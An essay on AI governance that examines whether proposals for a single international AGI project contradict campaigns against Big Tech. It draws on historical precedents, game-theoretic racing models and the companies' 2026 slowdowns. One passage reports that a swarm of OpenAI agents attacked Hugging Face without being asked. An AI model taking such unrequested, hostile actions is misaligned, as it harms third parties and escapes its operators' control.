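A plan can help the companies even if its supporters don't intend it to. MIRI's treaty might do so by keeping out newcomers, and a merger could benefit the companies' executives. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that many existing efforts might join one government project, and they did not propose excluding their own researchers. If the companies' current leaders went on to run the joint project, the campaign against Big Tech would have given them a monopoly they could not lawfully have created themselves.

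## Whether the complaints against Big Tech apply to a public monopoly

An exclusive project could leave OpenAI's executives more powerful, but none of its proponents wanted that. They wanted public ownership, which would remove some of the faults they saw in the companies and make at least one fault worse.

### What the advocates have said about the companies

In September 2023, Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, wrote in TIME that MAGIC would "take AGI development out of the hands of private firms" and give it to an international organisation. He meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

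Two papers followed in October. Hausenloy and colleagues objected to a "small group of companies" that worked behind closed doors and knew far more about their systems than anyone outside. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* took its sharpest lines from others. It quoted Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who had written that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether, when or why anyone builds transformative AI. It also quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded FLI, who joked that "responsible scaling", the name for the new safety policies, must come from the lobbyists who invented "clean coal".

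In late 2024, *The Compendium*, by Conjecture founders Leahy and Alfour with Miotti and other co-authors, extended the complaint to large technology companies. It said that "ideologically motivated" companies were racing to build AI smarter than people, that "Big Tech already backs them", and that countries were starting to join in.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) still warned that "a handful of companies" were speeding towards superintelligence, but he now asked governments only to prohibit it and proposed no joint developer. Any contradiction is therefore limited to his earlier plans, MAGIC in 2023 and GUARD in 2024.

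### The Future of Life Institute's two positions

The Future of Life Institute has funded work on a single joint AI project and has also campaigned against AI monopolies. In July 2024 it published details of a $15,000 grant to Haydn Belfield, a University of Cambridge researcher. Belfield proposed the plan to move frontier training into one facility with an inspectorate beside it.

In early 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, more than 500 times the size of Belfield's grant. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accused AI companies of "concentrating extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines" in its press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

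Hardin was announcing 33 principles that a coalition had agreed on in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes one headed "No AI Monopolies", which reads: "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship must be avoided." Another principle requires democratic support for the largest decisions about AI's place in society and rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree". In the preamble, which it signed alone, the institute worries about "unaccountable institutions", a phrase that could cover a public laboratory as well as a company.

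Belfield's facility would be a monopoly in the ordinary sense. A defender could read the principle as banning only monopolies that do all three kinds of damage. The facility would share its models, so entrepreneurs could still build products on them. But it would concentrate power however the principle is read, because whoever ran it would decide which models anyone trained.

This is weak evidence of hypocrisy. Funders often pay for research into ideas they do not adopt, and this grant was small and came 20 months before the declaration. Aguirre's 2025 plan leaves the companies in business under strict caps, which fits the declaration well. The signatories also agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, and they had little else in common. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has more than 900 of them, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser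 to Barack Obama. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, also signed, so the declaration's statement against AI monopolies cannot use the word in a very exact sense.

Under the declaration, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The principles do not settle who may develop it then, so the institute will have to be more specific if the ban it wants ever ends. If it chose a single project, it would have to give up its opposition to monopolies or limit that opposition to private ones.

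### Racing for profit

Miotti and Wasil promised in *Taking control* that a worldwide compute cap would "end the corporate race". It probably would if states enforced it, since MAGIC would have no lawful rival. But the cap would end the race whoever owned the remaining developer, even if a treaty gave the world's only licence to OpenAI.

Public ownership matters because it would change the developer's incentives. OpenAI would still want to sell products early, while MAGIC would have no shareholders expecting a return. However, its member governments would also expect results, and those facing elections would want some to announce.

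A public body can hurry even without a profit motive. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA was struggling to keep to an ambitious schedule, and its managers challenged the warning. The company's executives then withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

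Leahy and colleagues also blame ideology, which public ownership would not remove. A researcher who joined OpenAI because he thinks superintelligence will save the world would still think so at MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues would screen recruits for conflicts of interest. That could identify someone who still owned shares in his old company but not an enthusiast, and the scientists who most want to work on the world's strongest AI are likely to be enthusiasts.

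An exclusive project would answer this complaint fairly well, because it would end the competition between companies and weaken the commercial motive. But politicians and believers could still push it to go too fast.

### Decisions by people nobody elected

Voters would elect national governments, which would appoint delegates to choose or supervise MAGIC's directors. Citizens would find it hard to punish a bad decision so indirectly, especially if the law kept the decision secret. China would probably be a founding member, and its citizens do not choose their government in competitive elections. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site partly for its "technocratic governance", meaning government by experts, which fits poorly with the democratic oversight that Miotti and Wasil promised.

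Whether MAGIC would be more democratic than the companies depends partly on where one lives. American voters would lose control, because Congress can overrule OpenAI by passing an ordinary law, but to overrule MAGIC the United States would have to persuade the other members or leave the treaty. People in other countries would gain influence. A Kenyan voter, for example, has almost none over OpenAI today, but her government would have a seat at MAGIC, even if the seat came with little power.

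A joint project could also escape lawsuits and criminal penalties unless its members wrote an exception into the treaty or set up their own court for claims against it. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that the host country cannot control them. UN peacekeepers accidentally brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. Someone harmed by an OpenAI model can at least sue OpenAI, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause a catastrophe.

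### Lobbying against rules

Companies lobby because rules cost them money. In June 2026 Miotti complained that most politicians had heard only "the nice stories of sky-high profitability" that AI executives tell them. A public project would have no profits to protect and could not fund election campaigns.

The declaration forbids AI companies "undue influence over rules that govern them". MAGIC might not need to lobby, because it would already have the influence lobbyists seek. It would set its own thresholds and certify the regulators who supervised everyone else. Its staff would also be the only people who had worked with the strongest models, so governments would have nobody else to ask whether a stricter rule was necessary.

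The United States ran a public monopoly of this kind for nuclear energy. A 1946 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country, which can fuel a bomb or a reactor. The commission made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it both promoted private nuclear power and regulated its safety. During its weapons tests in Nevada in the 1950s, it assured people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. Congress later voted to compensate those who developed cancer. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and moved safety regulation to a separate agency, because critics had long argued that the commission cared more about promoting nuclear power than about regulating it. Although the commission had no shareholders, it resisted evidence that got in the way of its mission.

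GUARD would have less of this influence because a separate body would supervise countries. But the separation helps only if the inspectors can get expertise from outside the project they inspect.

### Private capture of the gains

Public ownership most directly addresses the complaint about money. Nobody would own shares in MAGIC, so nobody could become a billionaire from them. Any money its systems earned would belong to the public.

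Governments do not always share the income from what they own with the public, though. State ownership of oil has helped Norway build a fund for future generations, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's family has grown rich on oil money that citizens hardly see. Both countries would presumably be entitled to join MAGIC, which could divide its income fairly between governments without ensuring that any of it reached their citizens.

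Hausenloy and colleagues offer a poor precedent for sharing between countries. They credit TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, with letting developing countries obtain and produce lifesaving medicines. But TRIPS mainly protects patents, and it obliged most members to give the inventors of new drugs a 20-year monopoly. Poor countries could get cheaper HIV medicines partly by using its exceptions, which the American government and drug companies resisted until WTO members confirmed them in 2001. MAGIC would avoid the worst of this if it held no patents or licensed them freely. Its richer members would still have reason to ask for more than an equal share, since they would supply most of the money and chips.

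Private fortunes would also survive outside the project, because companies could keep profiting from specialised AI, and from their existing general models if the treaty let them keep selling those.

### One developer instead of a few

Anyone who objects to the small number of developers should object more strongly to a single one, whether it is publicly or privately owned. Critics of centralised projects point out that a public monopoly would also remove the rivals who might resist anyone who seized control of it.

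Miotti has rarely made this objection, though his language can suggest it. If there were fifty companies instead of "a handful", his 2026 complaint would be stronger, because fifty would be harder to stop. In *Taking control*, he and Wasil even listed the fact that "only a few companies" could build frontier AI among the conditions that made it a good time to regulate.

His plan for enforcement also depends on concentration in the chip industry. In June 2026 he noted that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. It uses machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and most of the designs come from Nvidia, so governments know where to apply pressure. A campaigner against monopoly would want more chip makers, but a dozen spread across different countries would make a ban on superintelligence much harder to enforce. This conflict with the campaign against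 Big Tech is more serious than a careless phrase about handfuls, and it applies to a universal ban as much as to MAGIC.

Other people worried about extinction do count concentrated power as a danger in itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July 2026, for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". The plan lists concentrated power, in countries as well as companies, among the problems that more time would ease. Under the agreement, "multiple companies across multiple countries" would keep developing AI, but more slowly. This could ease the race without creating a monopoly, although governments would have to watch several developers instead of one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accepts a monopoly on the condition that the leading country cannot slide into dictatorship.

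### What the advocates offer in defence

Hausenloy and colleagues openly advocate what they call "a monopoly". They defend it by arguing that, unlike the companies, it would aim to build powerful models as safely as possible instead of as soon as possible.

However, OpenAI once had a similar stated purpose. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit that would work for humanity's benefit, free from the need to make money for investors. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing, so it created a commercial arm and took a large investment from Microsoft. MAGIC would not need to please investors, and a treaty would be harder to change than a company's structure. But MAGIC would also need more computing power every few years, and the governments that paid for it could ask for something in return.

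The advocates can also say that the ban would treat everyone alike, since no company would lose its business to a competitor and no country would see another pull ahead. The announcement of *A Narrow Path* called for a response that was "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed with all the dangers that come from that". A reader described the plan as an "Intelligence Manhattan Project" with more concern for international stability and "a ban on competitors". Both descriptions are accurate, because a ban can treat companies and countries fairly and still favour the one organisation that it exempts.

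The most practical part of the defence is that most of the AI industry could carry on. Hausenloy and colleagues would give MAGIC control over only the small part of AI they consider most dangerous. They would leave narrow systems alone, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, so thousands of firms could go on competing.

That part may include few projects but have a large influence. Many companies build specialised products, such as legal or medical assistants, on top of a general model that someone else trained. Under the ban, MAGIC would be the only source of better general models, so these companies would have to wait for it to release one. MAGIC would also compete with specialised firms, because it would begin with narrow scientific AI and might look for a cure for cancer. A biotechnology firm could hardly sell a discovery that MAGIC was giving away. Patients would benefit,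 but the firm would have reason to complain about a monopoly.

One variant of MAGIC would help outsiders a little by including a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that researchers could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their use. This would benefit universities that cannot afford large data centres. But they would have to satisfy MAGIC, much as they now have to satisfy Amazon or Microsoft, and would have fewer alternatives if it refused them.

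### CERN and ITER

In TIME, Miotti offered CERN as proof that MAGIC could work. The MAGIC paper makes the comparison more specific in a footnote, noting that CERN keeps exclusive access to its own facilities, including the Large Hadron Collider. It also cites ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries are building together in France and that is too expensive and complex for any one country to reproduce.

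CERN and ITER control their own equipment, which is very different from banning everyone else's. For decades CERN competed with Fermilab, an American laboratory. CERN discovered the W and Z particles in 1983, and Fermilab discovered the top quark in 1995. ITER has private competitors, some of which hope to produce fusion power sooner and more cheaply, and they can carry on if ITER fails. But if MAGIC chose the wrong approach to safety, no outsider could lawfully try a different one on models of the same size.

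CERN is also a poor model for a project that keeps secrets. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Governments found it easier to share control of a laboratory whose results anyone could read. They would have far more to argue about at MAGIC, because its secrets might determine which country was strongest.

### The nuclear monopoly proposed in 1946

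Governments once discussed a worldwide public monopoly on a dangerous technology. In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee on atomic energy control under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a large government-owned electricity producer, led its panel of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out that March.

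The consultants decided that relying on inspectors would not work. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess a country's intentions. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police, and those who did would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive substances in medicine. Enforcement would be simpler than with inspection alone, because inspectors who found such a plant run by anyone else would not need to establish its purpose. The Authority's research would attract good scientists and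 keep them ahead of anyone who tried to cheat.

MAGIC closely resembles this plan, including in its sole developer and its control of a scarce ingredient. The consultants were more careful about seizure. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants among different countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead and would alert everyone else. A single site in Singapore would lack this protection.

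President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added demands that any country that broke the rules be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. Under this version, known as the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. His government refused to give up its veto or to let foreigners control its mines and factories. It also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the Authority. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could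 not go ahead without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Stalin already had a bomb programme and may never have intended to stop it. The Americans kept making bombs during the talks and tested two of them in the Pacific that July.

The Soviet objection resembled today's complaint about Big Tech. Soviet leaders did not care that the Authority would be publicly owned, because they thought someone else would control it. China could object to MAGIC for the same reason if the other members were mostly American allies. Washington might refuse, as it did in 1946, to give up its lead until it had seen the controls work. AI differs in that companies in both countries already build powerful models, so neither government would be surrendering a monopoly.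 That might make a bargain easier, but more people would also have something to lose.

After the talks failed, the two governments built up enormous nuclear arsenals. Both programmes were public and neither needed to make a profit, so a race can be just as dangerous without companies. An advocate of MAGIC could take this as support for a single project, since the problem was having two monopolies instead of one. But the failed talks also suggest how hard it is to replace two rival programmes with a joint one.

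Miotti's TIME essay omits the Baruch Plan, moving from the bombing of Hiroshima to CERN and the IAEA, which it credits with helping humanity survive. Governments accepted those two institutions because both required much less than the plan did, and neither took nuclear sites away from the countries and companies that ran them.

A few European states did go further in 1957 by agreeing to set up Euratom, which legally owns the civilian fissile material in its member countries. But power companies may use material they have lawfully acquired as they like, and military material is exempt, so France could still build a bomb. Even these friendly neighbours accepted common ownership only when it left them free to do nearly everything they wanted.

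### Which complaints an advocate can keep

A supporter of MAGIC can say without contradiction that "leaving this challenge to private companies is a very dangerous gamble", as Miotti did in TIME. He was objecting to private owners in a race. Under MAGIC, there would be no private owners and a race would be illegal. A supporter can also attack the companies for keeping the gains, as long as the treaty says how members would share the gains from MAGIC.

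The complaint about "unelected tech leaders" is harder to reconcile with support for a joint project. The two are consistent only if elected governments could overrule the project's directors and learn enough about their work to know when they should. One can also argue that the ability to overrule a developer matters more than the number of developers. On that view, MAGIC would be better than the companies only if its members could really stop it, and the MAGIC proposal does not explain how they would.

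A supporter of MAGIC could not sincerely accept the principle headed "No AI Monopolies". Hausenloy and colleagues avoid this contradiction because they call their own project a monopoly and attack the companies for other reasons. FLI comes closer to contradicting itself, but the small grant to Belfield does not show that FLI ever wanted the monopoly he described.

The MAGIC paper is most clearly inconsistent about secrecy. It condemns a "closed-door, highly informationally asymmetric situation" in which outsiders know far less than the developers, yet it proposes a laboratory with the secrecy of a nuclear weapons programme. Supporters could reply that MAGIC would keep secrets to protect the public, while companies keep them to protect their business. But OpenAI and Anthropic also cite safety when they withhold a model, and outsiders would have to take MAGIC's word for it just as they have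 to take the companies' word.

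## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

Supporters of MAGIC accept a monopoly, and the secrecy that goes with it, because they expect one developer to be less dangerous than several. Competing developers may cut safety work for fear of losing, and each additional developer is one more group that could make a fatal mistake. Either argument could hold without the other.

### A model of the race

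*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about competition mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

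Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The easiest case to calculate is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that n teams have all chosen the safety level s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

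s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent.

Because the teams cut their precautions equally, the most capable one still wins, but with a more dangerous AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. In the example with five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and then a one-in-five chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If all five took full precautions, it would be 0.2. An agreement to take full precautions would therefore make every team better off, but each could improve its own chances by secretly breaking it.

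The results change when teams know more. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when it is weak and fewer when it is strong. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Were the leader any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

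| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every case here, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception where teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

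The model gives as much reason to improve relations between rivals as to merge them. When teams know nothing, the risk depends on the hostility between them (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. The paper recommends joint projects, building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

Its most surprising result is that ignorance is safest. In 2013 the three researchers thought that real developers were close to this condition because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know their own strength fairly well, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic. As OpenAI explains in *People must remain in control of the future*, it has started to publish a measure of its models' progress that it considers commercially sensitive. In the table, such openness helps when hostility between companies is moderate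 and makes no difference when it is total.

The paper does not discuss a race with one team, but its model implies that a lone team, having no rivals, would take full precautions and the risk would be zero. The risk is zero only because the model assumes that full precautions are certain to work, a guarantee that MAGIC would not have. The model also assumes that the team is never impatient or mistaken. It gives a good reason to think that competition makes developers less careful than they would like to be, but it cannot show how careful a monopoly would be.

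A simpler game suggests when two companies could stay safe without merging. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always play safe earn 59 points each. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 points, or nothing if it has a disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 52 per cent, its average falls below 59, so neither company gains by abandoning safety while the other keeps to it. But two unsafe companies may stay unsafe until the risk passes about 92 per cent, because one that switched to playing safe alone would earn only 5.4 points. Between 52 and 92 per cent, both companies will play safe if each trusts the other to do so. Below 52 per cent, they would need an enforced agreement.

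These thresholds come from the prizes in the game and are not estimates of anything real. A disaster in the game also does not harm the safe company, so it resembles one company's ruin more than human extinction.

### Counting the chances of a mistake

More developers could be more dangerous even if they never raced. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of developers. The risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten.

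Real developers' risks are linked, because they train similar models with similar methods and hire one another's staff. A flaw in one company's approach is probably a flaw in the others' too. If all developers would fail in exactly the same circumstances, ten would be no more dangerous than one. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the common method fails for everybody, and each developer's own mistakes bring its total risk up to 5 per cent. With five developers, the chance that at least one fails is then about 9 per cent.

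Rivals may also catch each other's errors by publishing warnings, testing each other's products and hiring away employees who know what went wrong. A lone developer would lack this scrutiny. But for five independent developers to be as safe as one, rivals would have to catch about four in every five errors, cutting each developer's risk from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. That would be difficult, because some of the most dangerous work happens inside a company before any rival can see the model.

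| Developers | Independent risks | Mostly shared risks | Independent risks, rivals catch four in five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 10% |

The single project might also be more careless than the companies it replaced. If the companies' risks are independent, the project would be worse than five companies only if its own risk exceeded 23 per cent, so it could be four times as risky as each company and still be safer than all five together. If the risks are mostly shared, it would be worse once its risk passed 9 per cent, which is less than double the risk of a single company. How much carelessness to tolerate from the project therefore depends heavily on how far the companies' risks are shared, which nobody has measured.

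The calculation also counts only one chance of disaster per developer. If the danger comes with each attempt to build a much stronger model, one project that makes five attempts takes the same number of risks as five companies that make one each. A merger would then help only if the joint project made fewer attempts or took more care over each. MAGIC's stopping rule would do this, but a regulator could impose the same rule on several companies.

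### Forethought on a single Western project

In its 2024 note, the source of several of the worries about coups, Forethought also considers whether merging the Western developers would reduce racing and theft. A merger would end the competition between them, but Forethought expects this to help less than one might think, because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation could slow down separate companies. Competition also does some good, because companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

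The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool the West's chips and move faster, which might reduce racing. A country with a long lead has room to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when extra time for safety work is especially valuable. But China might merge its own developers in response and keep up. The Western project might become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. On balance, Forethought guesses that a merger would make the race with China worse.

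A merger should make AI models harder to steal. Spies would have fewer security systems to break into, and the project would have more money and government help to defend the one that remained. The project would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended site and would have a stronger motive after a merger. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

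Forethought comes down against a merger because it considers the danger of concentrated power much more certain than the benefits, though its note calls the overall effect "very unclear". It also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are governed, so it would prefer a well-regulated group of companies to an unaccountable monopoly, but also an accountable single project to an unregulated race.

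Miotti could object that this analysis concerns the wrong kind of project. MAGIC and GUARD were meant to include China, which would remove the rival that Forethought expects to speed up. The objection is sound if China joins. If China stays out, an international project becomes the large Western project described in the note, and the same doubts about racing apply. Forethought has since studied international versions separately in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

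China and the United States might also slow down without building anything together. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing is not in a country's interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe, brings smaller gains than its supporters expect and encourages the rival to race. Officials may not be persuaded. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), fear of falling behind could lead them to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If so, putting the companies under one government would transfer the decision about how much risk to accept to officials who are in as much of a hurry as the companies.

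### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to promise a pause in development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is good evidence for the racing argument, because a company without competitors would not need that exception. It also closely matches the case in the model where everyone's capability is public and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

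The companies have since described the same pressure. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that month that the company could not risk losing ground, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

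Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and cited the attack as one of his reasons. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

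Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and continued smaller experiments in the meantime. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. It would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January.

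Neither company merged with anyone or waited for all its rivals to stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei. A strict version of the racing argument, that no company can be at all cautious while others continue, is therefore wrong.

The pauses fit the milder version quite well, though. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is at most about a ninth of that time. Companies can evidently give up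 part of a lead for safety, but a delay longer than the lead would put them behind.

Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work is finished, and that the company kept releasing new products. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because it mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

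Amodei thinks competition can improve safety as well as harm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. Some public evidence supports the idea of such a "race to the top". In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

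Companies can copy each other's safety promises without fully keeping them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company but being ahead also speeds up the field.

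### Slowing down together without merging

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators block training that fails to meet safety standards. Such a law would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, at least within the United States.

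In the racing model, five fully hostile teams that know nothing about each other choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. If a regulator could force them all to choose 0.9, the risk would fall to 10 per cent, whereas merging the five into two without regulation would only reduce it to 50 per cent. It is hard to measure a developer's safety level well enough to enforce such a rule, and a monopoly's supervisors would face the same difficulty.

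Laws take time, so Amodei also wants the companies to agree on standards themselves. He warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law, which protects the public from cartels, generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so it can hinder a joint slowdown. The companies have asked for an exemption, which Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls "dubious".

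OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a standards body modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported the plan in September. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) calls the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and says that Meta and the chip maker Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

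Meta and Nvidia have their own interests, but critics of Big Tech have made a similar complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Companies that jointly decided how fast AI may advance would have some of the power of a monopoly and would still be privately owned. A law avoids this problem better than a private agreement, as long as the companies don't write the law.

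Governments have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) explains that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, both in Congress, want to go further than Amodei and outlaw superintelligence. Their ban would not need a merger either. The leading American developers also did not need to merge for their September accord with the White House, which provides for outside evaluators inside each company. Europe's EFAI laboratory, the only official joint project of these months, will not replace any company.

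The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Infobae, one of them, nicknamed the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, would merge the leading laboratories into a single organisation like CERN, which would remove their incentive to rush. Altman reportedly preferred an inspectorate like the IAEA, and OpenAI intended to decide within a year which path to support. These details come from a leaked account of an internal talk, not an official plan.

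One detailed plan for a slowdown would increase the number of frontier developers. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and AI researchers, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan addresses the group's fears of both extinction and permanent concentration of power, but it depends heavily on the agreement holding. If the agreement collapsed, the world would have dozens of closely matched developers who knew each other's strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 1 and full hostility, 24 such teams would run a 96 per cent risk of disaster.

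## Whether control of a single project can be divided

Dozens of evenly matched developers might race each other, while a single developer would have no rival to restrain it. Several writers have tried to avoid both problems by designing a project with most of the advantages of a monopoly that no person, company or government could control alone. Their designs variously divide the votes, the shares, the laboratories, the hardware or the power to switch everything off.

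### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published the most concrete of these designs in January 2026. It has five aims, in roughly this order of importance:

1. The plan must be politically feasible.
2. The project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time.
3. No single country should end up in control of superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project should benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal models or race.
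5. The founders should avoid making major decisions permanent.

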